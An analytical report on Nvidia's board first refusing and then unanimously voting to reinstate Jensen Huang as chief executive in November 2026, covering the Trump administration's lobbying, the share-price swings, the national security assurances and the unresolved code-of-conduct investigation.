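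Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, defended the refusal that evening in a Fortune article written with Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques, *Nvidia’s tutorial on genuine good governance* (Henriques, 2026). They praised Kress's handling of the call, argued that the earnings proved "once and for all" that Nvidia did not need Huang to flourish, and wrote that Jones had "definitely closed the door" on a return. Both claims were too confident, because Huang had run the company for the whole quarter they cited and Jones had described only what the board intended.

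The Fortune article's argument about accountability is better. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, had written on X that "Jensen made a rookie mistake. He had a board." The article replies that an executive entrusted with other people's money owes a duty to shareholders, and that Huang's backers wanted the money without the accountability. This answers Durov's objection to board oversight itself, but it is less effective against a shareholder who accepted the board's authority and thought Huang's return would make the company more valuable.

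Sonnenfeld and his colleagues also criticized people who shared their view of Huang. Elson had blamed dual-class shares, which typically give founders extra votes, although Nvidia has only one class of shares. Richard LeBlanc, a governance professor at York University, had proposed an independent chair. Sonnenfeld's group replied that Nvidia already had a lead independent director in Stephen Neal. That reply is weaker, because Neal's law firm had long worked for the company and the board had no chair until Huang resigned. In their view the real failures were Huang's poor judgment and the "faulty character and faulty process" of the board's oversight, though they welcomed the same directors' refusal to bring him back.

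Huang pointed to the breadth of his support, and the petitioners maintained that the board should reinstate him while it investigated. Jones's statement weakened the petitioners' case. They had asked for evidence that the woman from Megaspeed was a spy, but Jones based the board's position on personal conduct, and Huang had written that morning that he "did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA." Because Huang had largely conceded the conduct, the remaining dispute was over the penalty. His supporters could reasonably argue that losing him would cost shareholders more than forgiving him would.

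The directors would have had to weigh that drawback against the effect on employees subject to the same code, and against legal risks they could not yet measure. The Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed on Monday, according to Lichtenberg, which settles whether an official US inquiry was still open. Huang was also due to answer questions from three House committees in two weeks. The directors could refuse him now and still change their minds if those inquiries went well, but if they reinstated him and the inquiries went badly, they might have to remove him again.

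## From refusal to a unanimous vote, November 18 to 23

Nvidia's directors ruled out Huang's return on a Tuesday evening, and the best evidence suggests they voted for it the following Sunday. In between, the company's shares fell steeply, Trump came back from a trip to China, and his administration went from tolerating Huang's return to working to bring it about.

The directors have said little about their role. In the release announcing the reinstatement, Nvidia wrote that the vote followed "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang" and that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government." The company did not give the dates or number of meetings, say who attended, or name any official. Most other details come from Trump, who was eager to take credit, and from anonymous sources in press reports.

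### The days after the refusal

The talks with Huang may have begun before the refusal, since he had reportedly spoken with at least one director by then. But it is only an inference that this early contact was part of the "series" the company mentioned.

The directors came under pressure as markets fell. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose after the earnings call but fell sharply later that week in a sell-off that also hit other AI companies. Nvidia invests billions of dollars in other AI businesses, and some investors feared that this support would weaken or collapse without Huang. By Friday, November 20, the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year, according to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026).

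Huang's supporters blamed the board. Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on Friday that "Everyone in tech thinks the board made a huge mistake," except the directors, who he said "are not in tech." But the board included the former head of a chip-design software company, two technology investors and an engineering professor. Graham was also generalizing from the people he knows, such as startup founders, who don't elect Nvidia's directors.

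The legal risk grew in the same week. Huamani and Chan report that on Thursday, November 19, the California Department of Justice said it was asking Nvidia whether advanced chips or confidential information might have gone to China, and whether the company had misled investors and the public. California runs that inquiry, so no assurance from the White House could end it.

Huang's allies were also lobbying in private. They had started within hours of his resignation, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. The allies included Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood. One ally set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. The participants kept Colette Kress out of the talks, although she was running the company and they were discussing her job.

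### The administration's weekend campaign

Trump returned from China at the end of that week and asked Vance to talk to Huang. According to Stanciuc, The New York Times reported that the two men spoke privately over the weekend and that only a handful of top officials knew. Vance also worked to get the directors an assurance about national security and a statement that Huang faced no criminal charges. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also describes a weekend of planning by administration officials.

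An unnamed person told the Associated Press that the White House thought Vance, who had worked in Silicon Valley, had the stature to help directors overcome their reservations. Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report this in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* and also name two cabinet members who joined the effort. If the source was right, some directors still had doubts when the weekend began.

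The evidence for each official's role varies:

| Official | Reported role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | Argued to the directors for Huang's return | Trump's own statements on CNBC; unnamed sources for a call into a board meeting |
| Vice President JD Vance | Spoke with Huang and took Trump's case to the board | Unnamed sources; Trump praised his work on CNBC |
| Attorney General Todd Blanche and intelligence chief Jay Clayton | Consulted with Trump before he recommended the return | Trump, speaking to The New York Times |
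| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Helped persuade the board | Madhani and Rugaber, who cite no source for it |

Bessent's role is the most surprising, because a week earlier he had wanted the board to choose an outsider. If he then helped bring Huang back, Trump had settled the argument inside his administration, and directors who opposed the return had lost their most prominent ally in government.

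Trump told CNBC on Monday that he had been "speaking to the board directly and indirectly," according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (2026). Semafor reported that he had dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, attributes the Semafor report to one person familiar with the matter, whereas Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026) attributes it to several.

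According to the title of a video in CBS News' *Trump, tech leaders and investors cheer Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026), Trump said he called into the meeting. But Stanciuc reports that on CNBC he would not say who had spoken for him at the meeting. He very likely addressed at least some of the directors himself, but how forcefully is less clear. Tangermann writes that he chastised them, while Raw Story writes only that he made the case for Huang.

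Trump also urged Huang's reinstatement in a public post on Sunday, November 22. Nolan quotes a Truth Social post in which he called the return the "correct and proper decision" and wrote that the country "needs Jensen's leadership at Nvidia," but she presents it as a reaction to Monday's announcement. The directors were already hearing the same argument in private, so a public post probably had little further effect.

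Trump had several motives, according to Madhani and Rugaber. He had staked economic growth on AI, worried about the stock market and feared that a Chinese company would hire Huang. He also disliked seeing a founder lose his company over extramarital affairs. Huang had advised the White House on AI and donated generously to Trump's ballroom project.

Trump also had money at stake. He held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, up from between $615,000 and $1.3 million a year earlier. The White House said that outside institutions manage his portfolio by copying stock indexes and that he cannot influence their trades. That is a stronger defense against a charge of insider trading than against one of self-interest, since he could still know that he owned the shares.

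### The date of the vote and the terms of the return

Nvidia announced the reinstatement on Monday, November 23, before the stock market opened, but the directors almost certainly voted the evening before. Tangermann, drawing on Semafor's report, says they voted on Sunday evening, and Kahl also dates the vote to November 22. Raw Story, citing Semafor, reports that Trump called the board a few hours before the vote, and Trump told CNBC on Monday that it had been "a lot easier to convince them yesterday" than a week and a half earlier, which also points to Sunday.

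The company has not confirmed that date. Nvidia wrote in the release that the return took effect immediately, but did not say when the directors had voted. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive* (2026) takes the effective date of November 23 from the company's filing with the SEC, presumably a Form 8-K. The directors could still have voted on Sunday, because they can approve an appointment before it takes effect. The board had left a similar overnight gap before announcing the resignation.

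Huang returned as president, chief executive and director. Jones stayed on as chair, and Kress returned to being only chief financial officer. Nvidia's directors could put Huang back on the board without a shareholder vote because Delaware law normally allows a board to fill its own vacancies. Shareholders can vote on him again when they next elect directors.

Huang returned to a slightly different arrangement because the board now had a chair, Jones, who would supervise him after publicly rejecting his offer to return. "We have every confidence in Jensen," Jones said in the release. The company planned to hire a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee, but it announced no penalty or probation for Huang. It also did not say what would happen to the search for a permanent chief executive, which his return had made unnecessary.

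### The market's reaction

Nvidia's shares were up 29 percent just before trading opened on Monday and about 34 percent around midday, according to Nolan. The Business Times reports a gain of 36 percent. The S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent that day, according to Madhani and Rugaber. Nvidia's shares lost some of their gains on Tuesday.

CBS News reports that the return added $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. If a rise of 36 percent was worth $1 trillion, the company was worth about $2.8 trillion on Friday and about $3.8 trillion by Monday evening, close to its value on the afternoon of November 17, before Jones spoke. By this rough estimate, shareholders lost about a quarter of the value of their shares in the three trading days after the refusal and recovered nearly all of it when the board reversed its decision.

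Only part of the $1 trillion gain can be attributed to Huang's worth to the company. When investors learned on Monday that he was back, they also learned that the government saw no security risk in his return and that the president wanted Nvidia to succeed. Some of the gain was probably relief about what Washington might do. The broader market had also been falling, and part of Nvidia's rise may have been a recovery from excessive selling. Even so, the jump is much better evidence that investors wanted Huang back than the trading on November 12 or 17.

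### Why the directors changed their minds

Only something that changed between November 17 and 22 can explain the reversal. Nvidia had no permanent successor on either date, and Huang had already admitted to personal misconduct. His supporters had been campaigning for days when the board refused to reinstate him. By Sunday, November 22, the share price was much lower, the government was offering assurances, and Trump was lobbying the directors in person.

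#### No ready successor

The lack of a successor therefore can't explain the reversal by itself, but it left the directors with few ways to resist the pressure. The search could easily have taken months, with Kress doing two jobs while the company's value fell. Kahl thinks reinstating Huang may have been the least damaging option by November 22, but he blames the directors for having no credible alternative to offer investors by then.

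The directors may also have worried about where Huang would go next. Trump said he feared that a Chinese company would hire him, and told CNBC that the case was different because of "the vast amount of knowledge in his brain." Such a hire seems unlikely, because US rules have restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China since 2022, and Huang was already under investigation over his links to the country. An American rival was a more realistic worry, but there was little sign of one. A rumor that Huang was raising $50 billion came from a speculative discussion on the podcast Prof G Markets. EconoTimes reported on November 20 that Nvidia's announcement and filing on his resignation identified no startup, investors or fundraising.

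#### Supporters and shareholders

The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* describes how shareholders, thousands of employees and prominent people in Silicon Valley demanded Huang's return for days, but it gives Trump the deciding role. The directors had heard the demands from employees and executives before November 17 and refused anyway, so more signatures alone probably would not have changed their minds.

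A loss of roughly $1 trillion was harder to dismiss, because it fell on the shareholders the directors represent. On November 15, the analyst Dan Ives saw "no chance" of a comeback by Huang, but on November 23 he said the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back." Ives showed no inside knowledge of the vote, and his confidence afterward does not prove what the directors thought, but the market had changed a great deal between his two comments.

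#### New information

The government's intelligence reports had reportedly gone only to cabinet officials. The directors therefore learned something from a statement by senior officials that they could not have found out for themselves, whatever the statement's value as evidence.

Tangermann quotes Trump as saying that the directors had asked for an assurance about national security. They would have had little reason to ask unless they were already considering Huang's return, so the government's answer probably removed an obstacle for wavering directors rather than giving them the idea. The directors' only evidence about Huang's conduct came from their talks with him, after which they said they were satisfied with his candor.

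#### Pressure from the president

Trump claimed credit for Huang's return. When CNBC asked him whether Huang would have returned without him, he replied, "I believe my intervention was very important." He also said that the board "decided to do what we wanted to do," according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). Madhani and Rugaber quote him as saying in the interview, "I convinced them." The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, told Newsweek that Trump was "totally involved."

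Trump says he changed the directors' minds, but he often claims credit for popular decisions, and he made these remarks while the shares were soaring. The directors have neither endorsed nor disputed his version, and none of them answered the Associated Press's request for comment. In the release, they credited the government only with "input", which they cited only in support of their conclusion about national security. Jones said that Huang was "the right person to lead Nvidia" and that his return served shareholders, employees, partners and customers. By the company's account, officials supplied information and the directors made a business decision.

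Trump's remark about timing helps to reconcile the two. He said the directors were easier to convince on Sunday than a week and a half before, which implied that he had tried around the time of the resignation and failed. He attributed the difference to the fall in Nvidia's shares.

Most likely, the fall in the share price led wavering directors to reconsider, and the administration's assurance and Trump's lobbying then made it easier for them to approve Huang's return. Three directors had reportedly favored it from the start. The unanimous vote doesn't show whether the others changed their minds or whether some voted yes because they thought a divided vote would hurt the company.

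Trump's administration controls Nvidia's export licenses and was conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, so directors who turned down his personal request had to consider how he might respond, even if he made no threat. His intervention is therefore hard to treat as ordinary advice. For the same reason, the directors could honestly have thought that pleasing him was good for shareholders.

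### The dispute over the board's independence

Some governance experts called on the directors to resign, according to Huamani and Chan. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins told the pair that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. "The shareholders should demand a new board," she said. Peter Cohan, a management professor at Babson College, thought the directors should have listened to Trump and then kept to their decision. He argued that giving in had taught Huang he could do whatever he wanted and get away with it.

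These critics worried about two kinds of independence. One was independence from Huang, which Nada Kakabadse thinks long tenure undermines. She added that American business has a culture of "leader heroes," founders who people believe are the only ones able to guide their companies through trouble. In her view, a company eventually grows so large that it needs proper governance instead.

Long tenure explains the reinstatement better than the refusal, since the same directors made both decisions. The four veterans from the 1990s could not have carried a vote without support from newer directors. Nobody has named the three directors who reportedly wanted Huang back on November 17, so there is no way to tell whether the veterans led the reversal.

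Replacing long-serving directors would not make the board independent of the president. Stock exchange rules don't require directors to be able to withstand a call from the White House. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called the episode "crony capitalism" and told Huamani and Chan that the idea of an independent board "sort of goes out the window" if the president tells it what to do.

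Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Business Times that the intervention fit the Trump administration's habit of interfering in corporate decisions. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls the approach "Presidentialism" and thinks it is especially visible when a powerful chief executive is close to Trump, which can shield the executive from the board. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, groups the intervention with the administration's dealings with Intel and U.S. Steel and quotes an expert who calls them "chaotic state capitalism."

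In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Intel's board kept Tan, and Trump changed his mind after meeting him. The government then became a major shareholder in Intel, with a stake of about 10 percent. Nvidia's directors also resisted Trump at first, but unlike Intel's, they gave way when the consequences of resisting grew more serious.

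Members of Congress from both parties criticized Huang's return. Elizabeth Warren, the incoming Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee, called it "reckless" and said that Huang, other executives and the directors still owed Congress answers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democrat, wanted both Huang and the board to testify in public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Trump's involvement did not bode well for impartial federal law enforcement. Trump had publicly backed Huang while federal investigators were still examining Nvidia.

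The directors could reasonably defend their reversal. Jones's wording on November 17 had left them room to reconsider. Afterwards the shares fell by about a quarter, and senior officials told the directors that Huang was not a security risk. A director who ignored both developments to avoid embarrassment would have put personal reputation ahead of shareholders' money. On this view, the quick reversal showed attentiveness rather than weakness, and the market's response on Monday suggests that most investors agreed with the result.

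But a rising share price would excuse almost any founder whom investors admired enough. Madhani and Rugaber note that McDonald's, BP and Intel all parted with chief executives over relationships. None of those executives got his job back. Trump answered that Huang's talent made him different. Talent may be a good reason to pay an executive more to stay, but it is a poor reason to hold him to a lower standard than other employees. Kahl argues that directors are responsible for governing the chief executive, even if shareholders applaud him.

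The defense also depends on how the directors weighed the alternatives, which they have not explained. They could have kept Kress in place or brought Huang back in a lesser role until the investigation ended. Either choice might have cost shareholders money but would have preserved more of the board's authority over Huang. The directors may have considered both and rejected them for good reasons.

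Calls for a new board had produced no resignations by November 24. The same ten directors remained in office, and Huang's return made eleven.

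## The board's stated reasons

Nvidia's directors explained the reinstatement in two sentences of the company's November 23 release. The directors said that, after their discussions with Huang, they were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA." They also said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Those two sentences are the only explanation available for why the board abandoned the position Harvey Jones gave investors six days earlier.

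The table compares the release with the board's earlier positions. The row for November 17 covers what Jones told investors on the earnings call.

| Date | Confidence in Huang | Security | Conduct | Future role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 8 | "Has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team" | No reason to believe that national security or company secrets had suffered | Not mentioned | Chief executive during the investigation |
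| November 12 | None expressed, but thanks for his contributions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Resigned from all his posts |
| November 17 | None expressed | Mentioned only as part of his successor's job | Inconsistent with the code of conduct | No intention to reinstate him |
| November 23 | "Every confidence in Jensen" | No risk from his return | Satisfied with his candor; code of conduct not mentioned | President, chief executive and director |

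The board's reasons concerning Huang's candor, his ability to lead and the government's input were all new to investors. Until November 23, the directors had not publicly questioned his honesty with them or his ability to run the company, and they had never told investors that he was a security risk. They had previously given investors only one objection, that he had broken the code of conduct, and they did not repeat it.

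The directors also changed what their assurance about security covered. On November 8 they were writing about the past, and they promised that their inquiry would "examine all available information," according to the statement Nvidia published that day. Their November 23 assurance was about the future safety of Huang's return, which could be safe even if something had leaked earlier. They did not repeat their assurance about company secrets, which government officials would probably have known less about than Nvidia did.

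### Who gave the government's input

Mollman points out that Nvidia did not identify the officials who gave the assurances or the information behind them. The company also did not publish a letter or an assessment with the release. Most of what is known about the input comes from the people who say they gave it.

Trump has said the most about the board's reasons. *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat." He said the administration gave it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot." *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his claim that Huang "did nothing wrong."

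Trump had chosen his words more carefully in a post on Truth Social at 9:07 a.m. Eastern time that day. Trump (2026) wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return posed any risk to national security, and that the attorney general had confirmed that the government "does not possess evidence that he has engaged in any unlawful conduct." Trump was congratulating the directors on a decision they had already made, so they cannot have relied on the post. It may resemble the input they did rely on, though, because it covered national security and criminal conduct, the two subjects on which Vice President JD Vance had reportedly sought assurances for the board.

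Attorney General Todd Blanche backed Trump the next day. According to Gooding, in *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*, Blanche said at a press conference that there was a "collective consensus" among federal agencies that Huang's alleged affair with the Megaspeed executive had created no national security risk. Gooding does not name the agencies or mention any document recording their view.

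A consensus is somewhat surprising, because Reuters reported that officials disagreed about whether the executive had worked for Chinese intelligence. The agencies may have disagreed about her and still agreed that Huang could safely return. Or Blanche may have been combining the FBI's and the CIA's reported findings about her, which were narrower and did not address Huang's fitness to run Nvidia.

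With Blanche's remarks, the Justice Department publicly backed the assurance. The intelligence agencies' position is less clear, because Trump said he had consulted Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, but did not say what Clayton advised.

The directors wrote that they were confident there was no risk, though they had little chance to check any of this themselves. Trump's wording was more cautious. He wrote that the government had no reason to believe there was a risk, and on CNBC he limited the assurance to what the government knew.

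### What the assurance did not settle

On CNBC, Trump also claimed much more than he had in his own post. *Trump Flat Out Claims Huang Has Been ‘Exonerated’ While Calling Into CNBC* (Griffing, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials "did a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was "exonerated, I don't know what word you want to use." A listener could take that to mean that the government had no evidence of a crime, that Huang was no danger to national security, and that somebody had finished investigating him. Any one of these could be true without the others.

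A criminal case requires proof of a particular offense and usually of intent. To convict somebody under the main US export control law, for example, prosecutors must show that the person broke the rules willfully. An executive who carelessly revealed information, or who failed to notice that a customer was reselling chips, might have done serious damage without committing a crime.

The US government's guidelines for granting security clearances treat close foreign contacts and concealed personal conduct as possible concerns, even when no crime is involved, because either can expose a person to manipulation or blackmail. By this standard Huang may have been a smaller risk on November 23 than in October, since nobody could blackmail him with an affair he had publicly admitted. This is a good argument for the directors' conclusion whether or not the Megaspeed executive was a spy, but it assumes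 that Huang had no other secrets of the kind. That is one reason the directors needed to believe he was being honest with them.

The Justice Department may never have begun an inquiry into Huang himself, let alone completed one. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the matter said the department had not formally investigated him. When reporters asked Blanche on November 24 whether it had, he replied, "I don't understand the question." He defended Trump's claim by saying he would have told the president if the department had information that Huang was committing crimes.

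That reflects what had reached the department, so its value depends on how hard anyone had looked. It still has some value because US agencies had been gathering intelligence on the Megaspeed executive since at least the spring, and that work could have turned up evidence against Huang even if nobody was formally investigating him.

Other inquiries were certainly unfinished on the day of Trump's post. The Treasury was waiting for answers from Nvidia, and US intelligence was examining the executive's company, according to *‘A Great Patriot and National Treasure’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump urged Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. The directors' investigation was into a foreign intelligence effort against Huang, so Trump either meant some other review or had misunderstood theirs.

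Blanche repeated but qualified his assurance on December 6. He said there was "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). But he added that if the department learned that anybody at Nvidia, including the chief executive, had committed one, "they will be charged" (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*, 2026). On November 24 he had nodded when a reporter asked whether he had assured Trump that Huang would not be indicted. The two answers are consistent if the nod meant only that the department had no basis for an indictment at the time, but not if it was a promise.

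Some members of Trump's own party were unconvinced. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearing was about export controls and chip smuggling, so Scott was describing harm already done. Even if he was right, the directors could also be right that Huang's return added no new danger.

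#### The assurance as legal protection

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the assurance also mattered to the directors because of their own legal exposure. She told Rogelberg that the reinstatement became "inevitable" once it was clear that the board "was no longer going to be legally vulnerable." In her view, the directors might have been personally liable for poor oversight, or for going along with securities fraud, if they had not pushed Huang to resign earlier in the month. This worry could explain both why they let him go and why they wanted officials to vouch for him before taking him back.

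Rogelberg suggests that Trump was referring to a guarantee that the directors would be exempt from liability. Trump could not have given them one, because shareholders can sue directors under Delaware law regardless of the White House's position.

The officials could give the directors evidence that the board had informed itself before voting, which is part of what a court looks for under the business judgment rule. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, but only if someone chose those experts with reasonable care on the company's behalf. That describes a law firm or an investment bank better than it describes officials working for a president who was lobbying for the result. The directors probably did gain some protection, but less than Lipton's "no longer" implies.

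### Where "lack of candor" came from

Jones reportedly told employees on November 18, the day after the earnings call, that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor." *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (2026), a Fortune essay by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian published hours after the reinstatement, attributes the phrase to Jones, citing a WIRED report on the November 18 staff meeting.

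Kanchwala's *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'* reports that Nvidia had scheduled the meeting when Huang resigned, so Jones did not call it in response to Huang's offer to return. 凤凰网's *英伟达全员大会细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article based on video of the meeting, confirms that Jones spoke there and told employees again that Huang would not return. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* also reports that the board had raised concerns about Huang's conduct and candor before accepting his resignation, but it may rely on the same WIRED report.

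The board's chair apparently said this to employees, but the board did not say it to investors in any of the four positions in the table. The headline is slightly too strong, because Huang formally resigned and Jones also gave personal conduct as a reason.

The day before, Jones had mentioned only the breach of company standards to investors. Employees heard that Huang had also been less than honest, which is more serious in a chief executive because directors depend on him for much of what they know about the company. The sentence about candor in the November 23 release is best read as a response to the charge about his honesty. Investors who followed only Nvidia's announcements would have first learned of the directors' doubts from that sentence, which announced that the directors no longer had them.

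The directors have not said what they thought Huang had concealed. Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026) reports that he denied allegations of infidelity for weeks while fighting to keep his job. Sonnenfeld and his colleagues write that he misled the board about personal relationships, including the one with the Megaspeed executive. That would fit Nvidia's early description of his dealings with her as ordinary business.

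The directors may have been satisfied that Huang had now given a full account of what he had hidden, but they relied mainly on talking to him. Their investigators, who could compare his account with messages, travel records and other people's memories, had not finished. Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information" to the executive (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The directors had little but his word on such points until the investigators reported.

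Lawmakers who questioned Huang were less satisfied than the directors. After a long closed-door interview, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. The chair of the House China committee said he was not credible, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*. These lawmakers had political reasons to sound stern and weren't judging whether he had been open with his board, but their reaction is still a reason not to treat the directors' satisfaction as proof.

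Sonnenfeld and his colleagues compare the case with OpenAI, whose directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" and took him back within days. Most of those directors then left. The new board had a law firm review the episode, and expressed full confidence in Altman only when the review ended in March 2024. At Nvidia, the directors who had reportedly been misled decided for themselves that they could trust Huang again, before their investigators had delivered their findings.

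### Ability to lead

No director had publicly doubted Huang's talent. 凤凰网 reported that at the November 18 staff meeting, Jones called him unique and said it was unrealistic to look for another like him. If the directors needed assurance about his ability to lead, they were probably asking whether he was in a fit state to return and whether employees would follow him.

The directors had reason to question Huang's composure and his support among the staff. According to Bloomberg, Huang had lost his usual take-charge manner in his last hours as chief executive. Three current and former employees told The New York Times that his closeness to Trump and his position on AI safety evaluations had alienated some of the staff over the past year, though other employees campaigned for his return. In a few days of meetings, the directors could see that Huang had recovered his composure, but they could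 learn little about whether the staff still trusted him. Nvidia did not mention consulting employees.

### The missing code of conduct

On November 23, the directors addressed the code of conduct only indirectly, through a plan to hire a chief compliance officer. Rogelberg notes that the company had never had one. The directors announced no finding about the breach Jones had described on November 17 and gave no reason for overlooking it.

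Huang tried to give a reason when he spoke to employees the next day, November 24. Kabas (2026) published a transcript in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang's remarks at first all-hands meeting since reinstatement*. Huang said that he had resigned because he violated the code, and that he would have asked employees to do the same. He then raised the question of why he was back. Whenever somebody breaks the code, he answered, "the facts and circumstances are always going to be evaluated," and the directors had evaluated them in his case.

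Huang had conceded the breach, so only the penalty was in dispute. But he made the argument for leniency himself, and the directors have not explained which circumstances counted in his favor. He also denied that the government had given him special treatment (Ferreira, 2026, *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return*). That is hard to accept after the White House had described the president as "totally involved" in his return, since other Nvidia employees who break the code can't expect such help.

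#### The objection about enforcement

In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, corporate governance experts said the reversal damaged the board's credibility and cast doubt on its commitment to enforcing Nvidia's rules. One accused the directors of a "lack of courage." The worry is partly practical, because a manager who disciplines an employee for a relationship with a subordinate now has to explain why the chief executive kept his job, and an employee may decide that reporting a senior colleague is not worth the risk.

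Sonnenfeld and his colleagues base their objection on precedent. They argue that founders sometimes return after a dispute about how to run the company, as Steve Jobs did at Apple in 1997, but that executives who leave over misconduct or dishonesty usually do not. They cite Mark Hurd, whom HP pushed out in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor. They also cite Harry Stonecipher, who lost his job at Boeing in 2005 over a consensual affair that broke the code of conduct he had come back to restore.

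Altman does not fit this pattern well, because he returned even though OpenAI's directors had complained about his honesty. Boeing is the more awkward comparison for Nvidia. Its directors concluded that the affair reflected poorly on Stonecipher's judgment and would impair his ability to lead, although the woman did not report directly to him. Nvidia's directors reached the opposite conclusion about Huang's ability to lead, although his alleged relationship was with an executive who did report to him. They may have had good reasons, such as Huang's far greater importance to his company, but that reason concerns his value rather than his conduct.

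#### Replies open to the board

The directors could adopt Huang's own explanation. Companies seldom dismiss people automatically for breaching a code, and the wording The Business Times quoted from Nvidia's code prescribes no punishment, so always imposing the maximum penalty would be stricter than the written rule. To be convincing, the directors would have to identify the circumstances and show that they would weigh them the same way for a less valuable employee.

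They could also point out that Huang had already faced consequences. He lost his position, admitted the breach in front of the whole company and returned to a board with a separate chair. Few employees face anything so public. But he was out of office for less than two weeks, and Nvidia announced no further penalty. On the day Huang returned, Nolan listed the internal controls that Nvidia would place on him among the questions still open.

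The new post of compliance officer is a better answer, at least for the future, because somebody who reports to a committee of directors can investigate a chief executive more freely than somebody who works for him. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had also created the post of vice president of global intelligence. But on November 23 the company was only beginning its search for a compliance officer, and whoever takes the job will know how the board handled the most prominent earlier breach of the code.

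A disclosure rule also gives the directors a reason to argue that they enforced the code. Under SEC rules, a listed company must disclose when it waives its code of ethics for its chief executive, and failing to act within a reasonable time on a material breach that its executives know about can count as an implicit waiver. Nvidia did not describe the reinstatement as a waiver in its release. The directors could argue that they did act, by accepting Huang's resignation on November 11, and then made a separate decision to reappoint him. That may well be enough legally, but it is harder to explain to employees, who saw him return to the same job 12 days later.

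## The investigation the board kept open

The board was still investigating Huang when he returned to work on November 23. In the release announcing his return, Nvidia wrote that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion." The company set no deadline, did not promise to publish the findings, and named no consequences for Huang if they went against him. On November 8 the directors had promised further updates only "as appropriate," which left them free to decide what to disclose and when.

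### A widening scope

On November 8, the directors announced an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang and whether any secrets had leaked. They did not extend it to his own conduct or to Megaspeed's alleged diversion of chips.

On November 10 Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation. Kim once led the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan as acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York. In 2021 he and another lawyer, Anne Clark, investigated sexual harassment complaints against Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York for the state's attorney general. They interviewed 179 people, and Cuomo announced his resignation a week after the attorney general published their report.

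Trump had described the board's investigation as one into export-control compliance, which did not match the scope the directors had announced. By December 4, his description was partly right. That day Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its full quarterly report on time, and the notice contained the fullest account of the investigation so far. The investigators were now also checking for breaches of export control rules, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). It isn't clear when they started checking for these, so Trump may have known of a plan to widen the inquiry.

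The investigators were also examining whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke US law or company policies, including the code of conduct and the conflict of interest policy, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). They were looking into his relationships with multiple Nvidia employees, and into a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Separately, Nvidia was reevaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules.

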